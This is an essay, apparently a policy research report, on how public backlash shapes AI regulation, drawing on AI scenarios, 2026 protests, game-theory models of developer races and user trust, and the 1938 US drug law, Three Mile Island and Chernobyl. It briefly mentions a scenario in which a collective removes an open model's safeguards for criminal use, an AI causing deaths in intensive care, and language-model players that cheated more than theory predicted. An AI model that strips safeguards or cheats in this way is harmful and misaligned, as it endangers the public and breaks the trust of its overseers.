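Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, gave the public an even smaller role in *Situational Awareness*, a long essay from June 2024. He thought that perhaps a few hundred people, most of them in San Francisco and the AI companies, understood what was coming. He forecast an awakening among officials. Jumps in AI capability would frighten the Pentagon and Congress around 2026 or 2027, and by 2027 or 2028 the government would have its own AI project, modelled on the Manhattan Project. The wider public appears mainly by implication. Aschenbrenner complained that environmental reviews and permits would delay the power stations that AI needs, but said little about the people who use those procedures to object.

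The Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI* gives backlash a much larger role. It has five scenarios with two endings each, and warns that many people underestimate how strongly societies may resist the changes AI brings. In the ending "Decentralised mayhem", a company publishes the weights of a powerful model (the numbers that make it work), so anyone can run a copy. Civil society groups ask for regulation, but governments decline because hospitals and public services find free models useful. In December 2027 a research collective removes the model's safeguards. Criminals use the modified version to attack shops, logistics networks and city governments, and the public turns against the whole AI sector, with protests in several capitals. By the middle of 2028 the United States, the European Union and China have banned openly publishing models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing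 operations.

The law passes quickly, about six months after the incident, but it doesn't match the public's anger well. Most of the protesters don't distinguish between open and closed models, while the ban covers only open ones. Companies with closed models then sell cyber-defence to small firms that have no choice but to buy it. The one organised group in the story asked for rules before the disaster, but the Centre doesn't say what rules the group wanted or whether anyone used its proposals. Governments seem to impose the ban because they need to stop an attack, with the protests making them act faster.

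The same mismatch appears in AI Futures' *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?*, a later scenario in which an AI causes deaths in intensive care. Months of anger over unemployment and suicides lead to protests in several states. Congress allocates $1.5 billion for research on understanding and controlling AI, and passes a bill that makes the leading companies submit their models to the Department of Energy for national security tests. The bill was "long-debated", which fits Kingdon's point that a policy window needs a finished proposal. But it does nothing for people who have lost their jobs. The people who drafted it had been worried about something else, and the story doesn't mention them.

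### The marches and attacks of 2026

*AI 2027* places its march of 10,000 people in the period its writers were most confident about, since they thought their uncertainty grew substantially after 2026. By December 2026, a good deal of what they expected about public feeling had come true, but much less of what they expected about public action had.

AI was unpopular, and jobs were a large part of the reason. In an NBC News poll in March 2026, 26 per cent of American voters saw AI positively and 46 per cent negatively, a net score of −20 (Nolan, 2026, *Anti-AI sentiment is on the rise*). The scenario's score of −35 is for one company, sixteen months later, so the two are only roughly comparable. Gallup found that the share of young people who felt angry about AI rose from 22 to 31 per cent in a year, and attributed this to fear that AI was removing entry-level jobs.

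Actual crowds were far smaller than the scenario's. Platformer's *Inside the backlash to the AI war machine* reports that up to 500 people, by the organisers' count, marched on the offices of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta around the end of February. Some 200 had marched on Virginia's capital against data centres earlier in February, and about three dozen people gathered outside OpenAI in San Francisco in the first week of March. *'Stop the AI Race' rally outside Dreamforce in San Francisco* (Torrez, 2026) reports that a group called Stop the AI Race drew about two dozen people to a rally outside Dreamforce, a technology conference, in September.

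The widest protest was a walkout on 20 October in 50 American cities and college campuses. KQED's *‘Freeze AI Now:’ Bay Area Activists Rally Outside OpenAI Headquarters* (2026) reported about two dozen people at OpenAI's office. If every site had drawn as many, the total would have been around 1,200. An average of 200 per site would have matched the scenario's 10,000, but those people would have been spread across the country.

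Turnout is a poor measure of this walkout, however. It was organised by Irreplaceable, a nonprofit that climate activists, civil rights leaders and leaders of national labour unions had launched in August, to demand a freeze on AI development until the public and Congress could set rules for it. Irreplaceable's *National Walkout to Freeze AI* named 22 partners, among them the union National Nurses United, the climate group Sunrise Movement, the consumer group Public Citizen and Women's March. Most had members, staff and experience of other campaigns before they took up AI. A crowd of two dozen may reveal little about what a nurses' union could do in a hospital or a legislature. The partners may also have lent little more than their names, but two months after the launch it was too early to tell.

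The scenario also did not anticipate a protest like the one in March. In *AI 2027*, the Department of Defense quietly begins giving OpenBrain much more work in late 2026, and nobody outside objects. In 2026, OpenAI replaced Anthropic as the Pentagon's main AI supplier, and people were protesting outside its offices within days. They called themselves QuitGPT and urged others to stop using ChatGPT. Platformer's reporter met a climate worker who disliked data centres, a retired teacher who hated billionaires, a software engineer angry at the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic, and a professor who expected AI to kill everybody. Most of those interviewed used AI regularly. The reporter doubted that the protesters formed a coalition. The public in *AI 2027* is almost exactly like this, with people who share a mood but have different complaints.

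By October a wider set of groups had agreed on one demand, a freeze, but not on a reason for it. A sign at OpenAI that day asked for water for people instead of data centres. A freeze would suit both the person holding the sign and the professor. It may not keep them united for long, because Congress could offer one of them what they want and the other nothing.

The scenario also leaves out the residents who were already blocking data centres when it appeared, the families who sued AI companies over deaths, and the American midterm elections of November 2026. By March, political committees friendly to AI had raised almost 200 million dollars, more than twice as much as those in favour of regulation. Both sides evidently thought that voters, or at least the candidates who need them, could affect what happened to AI.

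There was also violence, which has no counterpart in *AI 2027*. On 10 April 2026 someone threw a petrol bomb at the gate of the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. An hour later police arrested a 20-year-old Texan outside the company's headquarters, where he was allegedly trying to break in with a chair. According to Nolan, he had a manifesto about human extinction. Two days later police arrested two more people over a gunshot near the house, but it was unclear whether they had been aiming at Altman. In November 2025, OpenAI had told staff to take shelter after a man threatened to attack its offices. These acts required no organisation and are weak evidence about the groups that were marching.

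### Backlash as a forecast of regulation

Policy forecasters base their predictions on the same thinly drawn public that scenario writers can excuse as a matter of plot. Brookings published *The coming AI backlash will shape future regulation* in late May 2025, when the industry was doing well in Washington. President Trump had repealed his predecessor's order on AI, and Congress was considering a ten-year halt to state AI laws, a form of preemption (federal law overriding state law on the same matter). The article predicted that a backlash could undo many of these gains.

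The mechanism has five steps: companies promote a new technology's benefits, problems accumulate, researchers and journalists document them, people lose trust and call for intervention, and policymakers respond with oversight and rules. The last step happens because politicians who dismiss the worries lose credibility. The evidence for the early steps is reasonable. A 2025 survey found that 72 per cent of American adults had concerns about AI, and the worry crossed party lines more than most issues do. For the last step, Brookings relies on history, citing cars, television and the internet as technologies whose problems led the public to call for intervention.

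The forecast gives no date, probability or particular law, so almost any AI rule passed in the next twenty years would fulfil it. It also depends on voters punishing politicians over AI, but people who tell pollsters that AI worries them may still vote on the price of petrol. The article's own account of 2025 is a problem for the forecast, because it describes documented harms and broad public concern while the federal government was moving away from regulation. The cycle may take time, but a forecaster would then need to know what sets its speed, and the article doesn't mention anyone who might speed it up, such as a group promoting a bill.

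### A race with no public

A formal model has to specify steps that prose can skip with a verb like "respond". The best-known model of competition between AI developers is *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman. Its only players are development teams. Each has a level of capability and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety finishes first. Its AI then causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

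A team values its own safe victory at 1, a rival's safe victory at 1 − e, and a disaster at 0, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0, the team doesn't care who wins safely, and at e = 1, it considers a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams know each other's capability and one leads by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the follower can win only by dropping just below s − Δ. Winning that way is worth about s − Δ to the follower, and letting the leader win is worth (1 − e)s. The follower therefore undercuts whenever

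s − Δ > (1 − e)s, which simplifies to s > Δ/e.

To stay ahead, the leader can be no safer than Δ/e, its lead divided by the enmity between teams. With a lead of 0.2 and complete enmity, it chooses a safety level of 0.2, and the chance of disaster is 80 per cent. If enmity falls to 0.5, safety rises to 0.4 and the chance of disaster drops to 60 per cent. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman found that more teams, more enmity and more knowledge of everyone's capabilities can all raise the danger.

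The result about information is surprising and useful, and the model's simplicity made it possible to derive. But the only loss from a disaster that enters the calculation is the teams' loss of their prize, and harm to everyone else is left out. A legal minimum for s would change every number above, but the model includes nobody who could ask for one.

### Users who trust or withhold trust

Later modellers added a public. *Trust AI Regulation?* (Alalawi, Bova, Cimpeanu and colleagues, 2024) uses evolutionary game theory, in which players copy whatever strategies are succeeding instead of working out the best one. The model has three populations. Developers either build a safe system at extra cost or cut corners. Regulators either enforce the rules at a cost or neglect them. Users either trust an AI system and adopt it or stay away.

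The users' side is simple enough to write out. Let a safe system be worth b to someone who adopts it, and an unsafe one εb, where ε is negative if the system does harm. Staying away is worth nothing. If a share x of developers build safely, adopting is worth on average

b[x + ε(1 − x)].

Trust spreads when this is above zero. For a harmful system, that happens when

x > −ε/(1 − ε).

If an unsafe system does as much harm as a safe one does good, ε = −1 and trust spreads once more than half of developers are safe. If the harm is four times the good, the threshold is 80 per cent.

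Alalawi and colleagues' main result is that neglect spreads among regulators if users adopt AI without checking on them, because a regulator who neglects the job saves money and loses nothing. Developers then neglect safety, and users eventually stop trusting AI. They found two ways to prevent this. Governments can reward regulators who do their job, which produces some safe development and some trust as long as the technology isn't too risky. Or users can adopt AI only when they see that regulators are effective. A regulator who neglects the job then loses the benefit it gets from adoption, and safe development can become established if enforcement isn't too expensive.

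A user of this second kind is a reaction function in the strict sense, because their only behaviour is to adopt if the regulator enforces and otherwise not to. This rule is much better than "a bad enough incident produces regulation" because it comes with a goal. When the harm from unsafe systems grows, the modeller can use that goal to calculate a new threshold, just as the economist could calculate the duopolist's new output when its costs changed.

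These users have no other options. The closest parallel in 2026 was QuitGPT, whose supporters moved from ChatGPT to Claude or Gemini. But QuitGPT had organisers, and its supporters objected to a military contract, which does not necessarily make a chatbot less safe for its users. People who live beside a data centre but have never used a chatbot have no trust to withdraw.

Two papers from 2025 extended the model. *Media and responsible AI governance* (Balabanova, Bashir, Bova and colleagues) added commentators who investigate developers or regulators and advise users. It found that good reporting could partly replace official regulation if someone covered its cost. *Do LLMs Trust AI Regulation?* (Buscemi, Proverbio, Bova and colleagues) used AI language models as the users, developers and regulators. The language models trusted less and cheated more than the theory predicts, and conditional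 trust sometimes made cooperation worse. The most hopeful result of 2024 may therefore depend on how the players think. In both papers, users still choose only whether to trust.

The modellers have a good reason to leave out organised groups, because doing so keeps the models tractable. Three populations with two strategies each give eight combinations, and three numbers describe the system's state. A researcher can find every equilibrium and check which ones are stable. A fourth population would double the combinations. Modelling a union with savings, allies and a memory of its last strike would require a dozen quantities that nobody has measured, and readers could no longer tell which of them produced the result. Leaving all of that out was probably right for a first model of AI regulation, but it means the models provide no evidence on whether organised groups matter.

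Some of it would be cheap to put back. In the 2024 model only a regulator can punish a developer. Suppose instead that harmed users can sue, that building a safe system costs c, and that an unsafe one brings average damages of L if everybody adopts it. If a share y of people adopt AI, safety pays when

yL > c,

even if every regulator is asleep. The addition is one number. Its size would depend on the courts and on how many of the people harmed had found a lawyer and each other.

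## The 1937 Elixir Sulfanilamide deaths and the US drug law of 1938

President Franklin Roosevelt signed the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which is still the basis of American drug regulation, on 25 June 1938. A liquid medicine had killed about a hundred people the previous autumn, and the Act is a standard example of regulation "written in blood", meaning that lawmakers act on a danger only after it has killed people. But Congress had been considering a new food and drug law since June 1933, so the case shows both what a campaign achieved before a disaster and what changed afterward.

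### The deaths and the recall

Sulfanilamide was an effective new treatment for streptococcal infections, and patients had taken it safely as tablets and powder. In June 1937 a salesman for the S.E. Massengill Company of Bristol, Tennessee, reported that customers in the South wanted it as a liquid. *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death* (Ballentine, 1981) recounts that the company's chief chemist then found that the drug dissolved in diethylene glycol, a sweet and poisonous chemical used as antifreeze. The company's laboratory checked the mixture for flavour, appearance and fragrance, but nobody tested whether it was safe or looked up the published studies of the solvent. In early September the company began sending out 633 shipments of Elixir Sulfanilamide.

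On 11 October the American Medical Association (AMA) heard from doctors in Tulsa, Oklahoma, that patients had died. The AMA's laboratory identified the poison, and the association issued warnings through newspapers and radio. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), then part of the Department of Agriculture, learned of the deaths on 14 October and assigned nearly all of its 239 field inspectors and chemists to the search. Massengill had already asked for the product back, but did not mention in its first telegrams that the product could kill. Inspectors checked thousands of order slips, questioned salesmen and listened to local gossip. A doctor in South Carolina told an inspector that none of his patients had died, but the inspector later found a bottle with the doctor's label on a patient's grave. The searchers recovered all but about six of the 240 gallons. The Scientist's *The Elixir Tragedy,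 1937* reports the deaths of 71 adults and 34 children.

The FDA had very little legal power to act. The Food and Drugs Act of 1906 neither required safety tests nor banned the sale of poisonous medicines. Officials could seize Elixir Sulfanilamide only because "elixir" implied a solution in alcohol, and the product contained none. If Massengill had called it a "solution", the company would have broken no law. The owner denied any responsibility for the deaths, and the company was liable only for the false label and paid $26,100 in fines, according to *Drugs that will take little lives* (Gaw, 2015).

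### The bill Congress already had

The attempt to replace the 1906 law began inside the government. Rexford Tugwell, an assistant secretary of agriculture in the new Roosevelt administration, knew the writers of *100,000,000 Guinea Pigs*, a 1933 bestseller about unsafe foods, drugs and cosmetics. He asked Walter Campbell, the head of the FDA, whether the law was as weak as its critics claimed, and Campbell said it was. Tugwell then got Roosevelt's approval and brought together officials and outside lawyers to write a new one. One of the lawyers was Cavers, who wrote a detailed history, *The Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938*, and admitted that he was biased in the bill's favour. Senator Royal Copeland of New York, a doctor and former city health commissioner, introduced the bill on 12 June 1933 and later admitted that he had not read all of it.

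The FDA's *Part II* records that the agency wanted quality standards for food, a ban on false claims about what drugs could cure, and powers over cosmetics, medical devices, factories and advertising. The bill did not require anyone to prove a drug safe before selling it. The drafters had instructions to keep the FDA as a policing body that caught offenders after the event. Cavers thought a workable licensing system would protect consumers much better, but the fights that followed convinced him that Congress would never have accepted one.

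The law barred agencies from spending public money to influence Congress on a pending bill, so FDA officials assembled an exhibition of products they could not easily stop under the 1906 act. A columnist named it the Chamber of Horrors. One exhibit was Banbar, an extract of a harmless weed that its maker sold as a treatment for diabetes, though a diabetic who took it in place of insulin would die.

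Outside the government, the bill's most reliable supporters were national women's organisations, including the League of Women Voters. When Copeland weakened the bill in January 1934 to reduce the opposition, public groups disagreed over whether a weaker law was worth having. The women's organisations were disappointed but increased their efforts. Consumers' Research, the most militant consumer group, condemned the changes and wanted Copeland removed from the hearings because he gave health talks on a radio programme that advertised yeast. Cavers believed that these attacks led liberal groups to give up on the bill and withhold help that might have prevented worse changes.

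The bill's opponents had more political leverage. Nearly every congressional district contained businesses that made or sold food, drugs or cosmetics. Publishers feared for their advertising revenue, and most of the press ignored the bill. The *New York Times* seems to have put it on the front page once in five years, to report a disturbance in the Senate galleries. Manufacturers of patent medicines, which the public could buy without a prescription, wanted to stop the FDA from seizing a product in many places at once. Apple growers, who sprayed their fruit with lead and arsenic, wanted judges to be able to overrule the government's limits on the residue. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which already supervised advertising, lobbied hard to keep that power for itself. Roosevelt wanted a law but gave other legislation priority.

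Few of these opponents expected to keep the 1906 law forever. Their sales depended on goodwill, and defeating the bill might have convinced customers that they had something to hide, so they aimed for a law narrow enough to accept. Cavers wrote that there was "seldom reason to doubt" that some new law would pass.

A drug bill nearly became law in June 1936. The Senate had passed a version in May 1935, and the House passed its own by 151 votes to 27 on 19 June 1936. Negotiators settled most of the differences but could not agree on who should regulate advertising. Copeland offered a compromise that gave the FDA authority only over advertising that affected health. The House rejected it the next evening by 190 votes to 70, and the bill died. The Senate passed another bill on 9 March 1937, but the House had still not acted on it when people began dying from Elixir Sulfanilamide that autumn.

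### What the deaths changed

The deaths first gave officials a new chance to make their case. Campbell complained publicly that the FDA had been forced to act on "a technical and trivial charge of misbranding". In November the Senate asked the Department of Agriculture for a full account of the deaths. The report by Henry Wallace, the secretary of agriculture, included a letter to Roosevelt from the mother of Joan Nidiffer, a six-year-old who had died, and a photograph of the girl.

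The second effect was a short, separate bill on new drugs, which Copeland introduced before the end of 1937. It banned any drug "not generally recognized as safe for use" from interstate trade unless the secretary of agriculture had found that it was not unsafe. Companies would have to satisfy the government before selling such a drug, whereas under the old system the government had to find a bad product on the market and prove its case. The main bill contained no such rule, and Cavers conceded that the deaths might well have happened even if Congress had passed it in 1933. That bill would only have let the FDA seize the medicine for being dangerous instead of for having the wrong name.

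The third effect was speed, at least for this one proposal. The Senate passed Copeland's short bill on 5 May 1938 without debate. Representative Virgil Chapman of Kentucky had introduced a more complete version, and a House committee added it to the main bill.

The rest of the bill did not fare as well. In March 1938, five months after the first reports of deaths, Congress left food and drug advertising with the FTC. The main bill, which the House passed on 1 June, included a clause the apple growers wanted. It would have let a single district court suspend a regulation nationwide. Wallace had warned that keeping the 1906 law would be better than passing the bill in that form. Consumer groups protested more strongly than at any earlier stage, and negotiators from the two houses then softened the clause. Congress gave the bill final approval on 13 June.

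| Provision | Bill of June 1933 | Act of June 1938 |
|---|---|---|
| Regulation of cosmetics | Yes | Yes |
| Power to seize a drug that is dangerous when used as directed | Yes | Yes |
| FDA control of advertising | Yes | No, the FTC kept it |
| Several official quality grades for a food | Yes | No, Copeland gave this up in 1934 |
| Proof of safety before a new drug goes on sale | No | Yes, added after the deaths |

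Copeland introduced the original bill just over five years before Roosevelt signed the act, and the AMA received the first reports of deaths only eight and a half months before the signing. Most of the act took another year to come into force, as Hoge, in *An Appraisal of the New Drug and Cosmetic Legislation*, told the industries he represented.

The case mostly fits Kingdon's account of policy windows, since a finished proposal was waiting when the deaths drew attention to drug law. The exception is the safety clause, the act's most important new rule, which drafters wrote after the deaths. They could do so within weeks because they had already spent four years on drug law and had a larger bill to attach it to.

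### How much the disaster explains

In *Policy Tragedy and the Emergence of Regulation*, Carpenter and Sin (2007) used the 1938 act to examine what they call the tragedy narrative, in which a dramatic event shows the public what an unregulated market can do and the outcry pushes elected officials to regulate. They note that scholars have told versions of this story for decades, as an alternative to the theory that industries capture the agencies that regulate them. Their research drew on the files of the FDA, the AMA, Copeland and the congressional committees. Macaulay Honors College's *Influences on National Food Safety Policy* (2010) cites their finding that the FDA campaigned indirectly for the law by using pamphlets and radio talks to publicise dangerous foods and medicines.

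Carpenter developed the argument in *Reputation and Power*, his 2010 history of the FDA. According to a review in Asterisk by a former FDA employee, he denies that catastrophe was the "mother" of American drug policy. He gives most of the credit to the agency and its allies in Congress, who shaped how people understood the disaster.

The early news coverage is good evidence for this. Reason's *The Conquering Bureaucracy*, another review of the book, recounts that the press at first played the deaths down as a matter of Black southerners taking a remedy for venereal disease. FDA officials then took reporters along on the hunt for the remaining bottles, and Wallace distributed the photograph of Joan Nidiffer, who was white. The story gained wide sympathy only after that. Asterisk repeats the claim that most victims were African-American men, while Reason calls the early portrayal inaccurate,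 because the medicine had sold nationally and killed many kinds of people. About a third of the dead were children. The death toll was the same before and after the photograph appeared, so it can't explain the change in the response.

This evidence shows how officials used the disaster, but it doesn't show that they would have won the safety clause without one, and Carpenter doesn't claim that they would have. In WNYC Studios' *The Life and Times of the FDA*, he said the sulfanilamide deaths were the main cause of approval before sale. He also said reform takes both a sense of crisis and an agency that people trust.

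Other sources give the disaster more weight. Junod (2018), in *Commemorating the 80th anniversary*, acknowledges the women's groups and the Chamber of Horrors but says a drug crisis pushed the bill into law. Paul Wax, a medical toxicologist who studied the case, told The Scientist that "it took a disaster like this". The 2026 article *Path dependency and the rescuing of the biomedical research enterprise* gives it the most weight, describing the poisoning as enough to make lawmakers accept animal testing of new drugs, in a clause they added in haste.

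Wax is probably right about the safety clause, which none of the main bills had included before the deaths. But "sufficient" is too strong. Campbell pointed out in 1937 that dinitrophenol, another new drug, had been killing and blinding people for years and was still doing so. Cinchophen, a painkiller, had caused fatal liver damage. Neither drug's harms had got a bill through Congress, even though one was pending. Deaths from these drugs were slower and more scattered than those from the Elixir, which made them poor focusing events, and they involved no urgent nationwide search for a single company's product.

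The size of the public outcry is also uncertain. Cavers wrote that the act never attracted widespread public attention, and that five months after it passed, consumer organisations were still writing to the FDA to ask what had happened to the bill. Cavers had no polls, and a mother's letter can influence members of Congress without affecting wider public opinion. Still, only a few officials, legislators and women's organisations stayed with the bill for five years. Lippmann would have expected the officials and legislators to last that long, but not the women's organisations.

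### What a forecaster in 1936 would have missed

A forecaster in the spring of 1936 would have been right to predict that Congress would not pass a new drug law until a medicine killed a large number of people. The forecaster would also have been right to expect such a disaster to achieve something the campaign had not. The deaths led to a form of licensing for new drugs, which Cavers doubted Congress would have accepted in the original bill.

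But the reasoning would have been poor. Within a few weeks Congress nearly passed a law without any disaster, and failed only because of a dispute over which agency should police advertising. Anyone watching only for deaths would have missed that. They would also have had no reason to expect the law to cover cosmetics and food standards, because those parts came from a bill that preceded the deaths usually cited as the reason for it, much as the AI Kill Switch Act preceded the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident of July 2026. And they might have expected public anger to strengthen the whole bill, but months after the deaths Congress refused to give the FDA control of advertising.

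The timing would also have misled them about how long a national government needs to turn a hundred deaths into a law. Congress took eight and a half months, but it already had a bill that both houses had debated. If the same medicine had gone on sale in 1932, there would have been no bill, no exhibition and no campaign by women's organisations, and the administration in office would have been one of several that had ignored the FDA's complaints about the existing law.

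## Nuclear power after Three Mile Island and Chernobyl

Writers on AI sometimes hope for or fear a "Chernobyl for AI", an accident bad enough to turn the public against the technology and stop its growth. Fallout from the real Chernobyl crossed much of Europe within days in 1986, so the accident's effects can be compared between countries with strong and weak anti-nuclear movements. The American drug deaths of 1937 don't allow this comparison because they happened in only one country, and nobody can see what they would have led to without a campaign for a new law. The earlier accident at Three Mile Island in the United States is better evidence on how people who have never protested become activists.

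### Three Mile Island, 1979

On 28 March 1979, the second reactor at Three Mile Island, a nuclear power station near Harrisburg, Pennsylvania, partially melted down, and radioactive gas escaped. Time's *Three Mile Island Nuclear Nightmare* called it the worst accident in the history of American nuclear power. Missouri Western State University's *Walter Cronkite* (2016) blames stuck valves, misread gauges and poor decisions. More than 100,000 people fled their homes. According to ETHW's *Panic at Three Mile Island*, the accident caused no deaths or injuries at the plant or nearby, but many local people did not believe official assurances about the radiation.

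*Lessons from Three Mile Island for AI Warning Shots*, an essay written for a research fellowship on existential risk, reports that about 60 per cent of Americans supported building nuclear plants before the accident and about 30 per cent opposed it. Just after the accident, support and opposition were each at about 45 per cent. Support seems to have recovered within a few months, then fallen again, partly because an official report on the accident brought a second wave of news coverage.

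Several earlier reactor accidents in the United States had attracted far less attention, although some killed people. The essay attributes the difference mainly to distrust of the industry and to the media. *The China Syndrome*, a film about a near-meltdown and a cover-up, had opened less than two weeks before the accident, and the plant's operator soon had to withdraw assurances it had given. But by 1979, unlike in the 1950s, opponents of nuclear power had also organised.

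The Clamshell Alliance, a New England group, had spent three years trying to stop construction of a nuclear plant at Seabrook, New Hampshire, before the accident at Three Mile Island. Police arrested 18 people at its first act of civil disobedience in 1976 and more than 1,400 the following spring, and a later rally drew some 18,000. A former staff member recalled in Waging Nonviolence (2024) that when news of the accident came, activists and journalists from around the world called the group's office to ask for its opinion. The Harvard Crimson's *Boston Nuclear Fallout* reported that 2,500 people came to a rally on Boston Common that the group had planned only two days earlier.

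The plant also had local opponents. Time reported that about 100 people from the Goldsboro area had rallied in May 1977 and released balloons with tags warning that fallout could travel as far as the balloon had. Chauncey Kepford, one of their leaders, told a federal appeal panel that the second reactor was "an accident just waiting to happen". Opponents lost a 1978 court case to keep the reactor from operating fully. It had been running at full capacity for about five weeks when it failed.

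### How an accident makes activists

In 1981 the sociologist Edward Walsh published a study of protest in the communities around Three Mile Island. Many sociologists then held that every society contains enough discontent to supply a movement, so whether one appears depends on money, leaders and organisation. Walsh found that anti-nuclear activity in the Harrisburg region increased greatly after the accident, and he attributed the increase to a *suddenly imposed grievance*. Thousands of people who had lived near the reactor without objecting to it acquired the same complaint against the same company within a week. They had just evacuated with their children, so nobody had to persuade them that the plant affected their lives.

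Neal (1983), in *Resource Mobilization in the Case of Emergent Citizen Groups in Disaster*, concluded from Walsh's work that discontent varies and that researchers should measure it. But Walsh did not think the accident alone explained the protest. Williams and Payne (1985), in *Emergence of interest groups on hazardous waste siting*, cite the same study for the point that groups form more easily where "an organized protest ideology is already available". Activists around Harrisburg already offered one, so a before-and-after comparison of that region can't show what effect the accident would have had in a place without them.

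*Differential Paths to Political Activism* (Cable, Walsh and Warland, 1988) compares four protest groups that formed in response to the accident, using a survey, newsletters and fieldwork. In two communities, most people joined without being recruited by friends and worked together because they shared a grievance. In two larger communities, many activists had protested before and recruited through existing friendships. The groups still differed in their networks and ideology two years after the accident. Walsh's mechanism therefore describes the first two groups, while the other two look more like extensions of an existing movement.

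New citizens' groups can be cheap to start. Neal used more than 140 interviews to study 17 American groups concerned with floods, toxic waste, earthquakes and other hazards. Women led 11 of them. Most ran on very little money, and members' spare time mattered more. But the groups also relied on larger regional organisations for advice, contacts and pamphlets, so a group formed after an accident may still depend on organisations that already existed.

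### What Three Mile Island changed

The Three Mile Island accident brought the anti-nuclear movement larger crowds, including more than 200,000 people at a rally in New York, but did not win it the argument. In Austin, Texas, campaigners wanted the city to pull out of a nuclear project, though a February poll had found that nearly 60 per cent of people wanted to stay. The city voted nine days after the accident, and the campaigners lost with 49 per cent, The Dickinsonian reported, a much closer result than the poll had suggested.

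After the Three Mile Island accident, President Jimmy Carter appointed a commission of inquiry, and the federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) temporarily stopped licensing new reactors. New rules on how to run reactors followed, with changes to operator training, control-room design, radiation protection and emergency planning. *Lessons from Three Mile Island for AI Warning Shots* argues that reform of the NRC did little to reduce the risk of a meltdown, and that the industry's efforts to police itself worked better.

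Many of Three Mile Island's neighbours wanted the plant to stay closed. Judith Johnsrud, who helped lead a statewide coalition against nuclear power, told a rally that her group had asked a federal court to rule the reactor's licence invalid, The Sentinel reported. One resident recalled in PA Post that a local group testified at NRC hearings on evacuation and got nowhere. On the first anniversary of the accident, police arrested scores of people who blocked the gates. The plant's undamaged reactor restarted in 1985 and ran for another 34 years.

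The same resident credited the accident with the long absence of new nuclear plants in the United States. People who use Three Mile Island as a precedent most often have this effect in mind, but it is the weakest part of the case, because reactor orders collapsed four years before the accident. American utilities ordered about 40 reactors in 1973, four in 1975 and two in 1978. Demand for electricity was growing more slowly than they had expected, and reactors were becoming much more expensive to build. Utilities eventually cancelled every reactor they had ordered from 1974 to 1978. The accident probably did make a recovery less likely, since any utility considering a new order now faced stricter rules and a more hostile public.

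### Chernobyl in four countries

On 26 April 1986 a reactor exploded at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, and burned for days. People in western Europe could not see the radiation, and most of the harm it might do them would appear years later, so they relied on officials, journalists and campaigners to tell them how worried to be.

In *The Political Construction of the Nuclear Energy Issue* (1995), the sociologists Koopmans and Duyvendak used the Chernobyl accident to test whether suddenly imposed grievances drive protest. If they do, countries that suffer the same shock should react similarly. Koopmans and Duyvendak recorded every anti-nuclear protest reported from 1975 to 1989 in one national newspaper from each of four countries. They counted protests in four-month periods and divided the number of participants by the country's population. Organisers and police often disagree about crowd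 sizes, so Koopmans and Duyvendak always used the highest figure in the report. This inflates the totals, but does so in every country.

| Country | Situation before the accident | Protest after it | Participants per million people, 1975–89 |
|---|---|---|---|
| West Germany | A large campaign against a reprocessing plant at Wackersdorf | A surge, with mass demonstrations, blockades and sabotage | 26,000 |
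| Switzerland | Construction of a disputed plant at Kaiseraugst about to begin | A few mass demonstrations | 24,000 |
| Netherlands | A movement that had mostly dispersed after a failed campaign in 1981 | No change | 15,000 |
| France | A marginal movement, with every major party in favour of nuclear power | Slightly more protests but hardly more people | 9,000 |

The contrast between West Germany and France was visible at the border. At Kehl, on the German side of the Rhine, officials forbade children to play on the grass, and lettuces stayed in the ground. On the French side, officials declared very similar lettuces harmless. Germans demonstrated against the French power station at Cattenom, but people in France did not.

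Koopmans and Duyvendak give two main reasons. The first is that the German movement was already active. Less than a month before the accident, 80,000 people had demonstrated at Wackersdorf, so the movement had organisers, public attention and a building site to march on. The second is that many French activists had given up. Their movement had backed the Socialists in the hope that they would cut the nuclear programme, but the Socialists took office in 1981 and continued it almost unchanged.

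The second reason is that German politics gave protesters more openings. The Social Democrats, the main opposition party, had opposed the Wackersdorf plant since 1984, and after the accident even some politicians in the governing parties expressed doubts. The federal government, like the French government, said there was no acute danger. But West German states and towns could act on their own, and several closed playgrounds and banned the sale of fresh vegetables. Parents who heard conflicting messages from the federal government and their town hall had reason to doubt both. In France, hardly anyone in authority contradicted the official claim that the radioactive cloud had stopped at the border.

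French people had not been so quiet in the 1970s. German campaigners learned from French ones early in the decade, and French protesters helped occupy the site of a planned reactor at Wyhl, Germany, in 1975. Resources' *The Nuclear Power Controversy in Western Europe* describes French protest in those years as at least as widespread and intense as protest elsewhere, but says that French courts, parties and local governments gave protesters no way to affect policy. This history makes it hard to attribute the silence of 1986 to national enthusiasm for nuclear power.

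### Fallout, energy and opinion

The shock from Chernobyl differed among the four countries. Average radiation doses in the year after the accident were moderate by European standards in West Germany and Switzerland, where protest clearly increased, and low in France and the Netherlands, where it hardly increased. This is also the pattern we would expect if people simply protested in proportion to the fallout.

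Koopmans and Duyvendak reply that nobody could have known the average radiation doses in the first weeks. The reactor was still burning, the wind kept changing, and some places in France recorded up to 400 times normal radiation levels. They also note that mass demonstrations took place at Brokdorf, in a part of northern Germany that got little fallout, while there were almost none at the two Dutch power stations. This is good evidence against a purely local effect of fallout, but weaker evidence against a national one, because people at Brokdorf watched the same television news as people in Bavaria. Austria, Finland and Sweden would have made a better test, since the first two had higher average doses than West Germany and Sweden had a similar one, but the newspaper data do not cover them.

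Energy imports alone can't explain why nuclear power had more support in France than in Denmark. France had little coal or oil of its own, which may have given it more reason to accept reactors. But Denmark was the most dependent on imported energy of the eight countries where Koopmans and Duyvendak compared public opinion, and it built no nuclear power stations. By 1987, the share of Danes who found the risks of nuclear power unacceptable exceeded the share who found it worthwhile by 49 percentage points. In France, supporters led by 3 points.

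Koopmans and Duyvendak propose that the success of nuclear power's opponents shapes public opinion. In 1978, opponents were slightly ahead in France and behind in Denmark and Italy. By 1988, France had built a little more nuclear capacity, relative to its total electricity production, than it had planned in 1974, while Denmark and Italy were producing no nuclear power. Opinion had moved in the same direction as policy. Koopmans and Duyvendak think that people who see no chance of stopping something come to regard it as a fact of life, whereas a programme's cancellation looks like proof that something was wrong with it.

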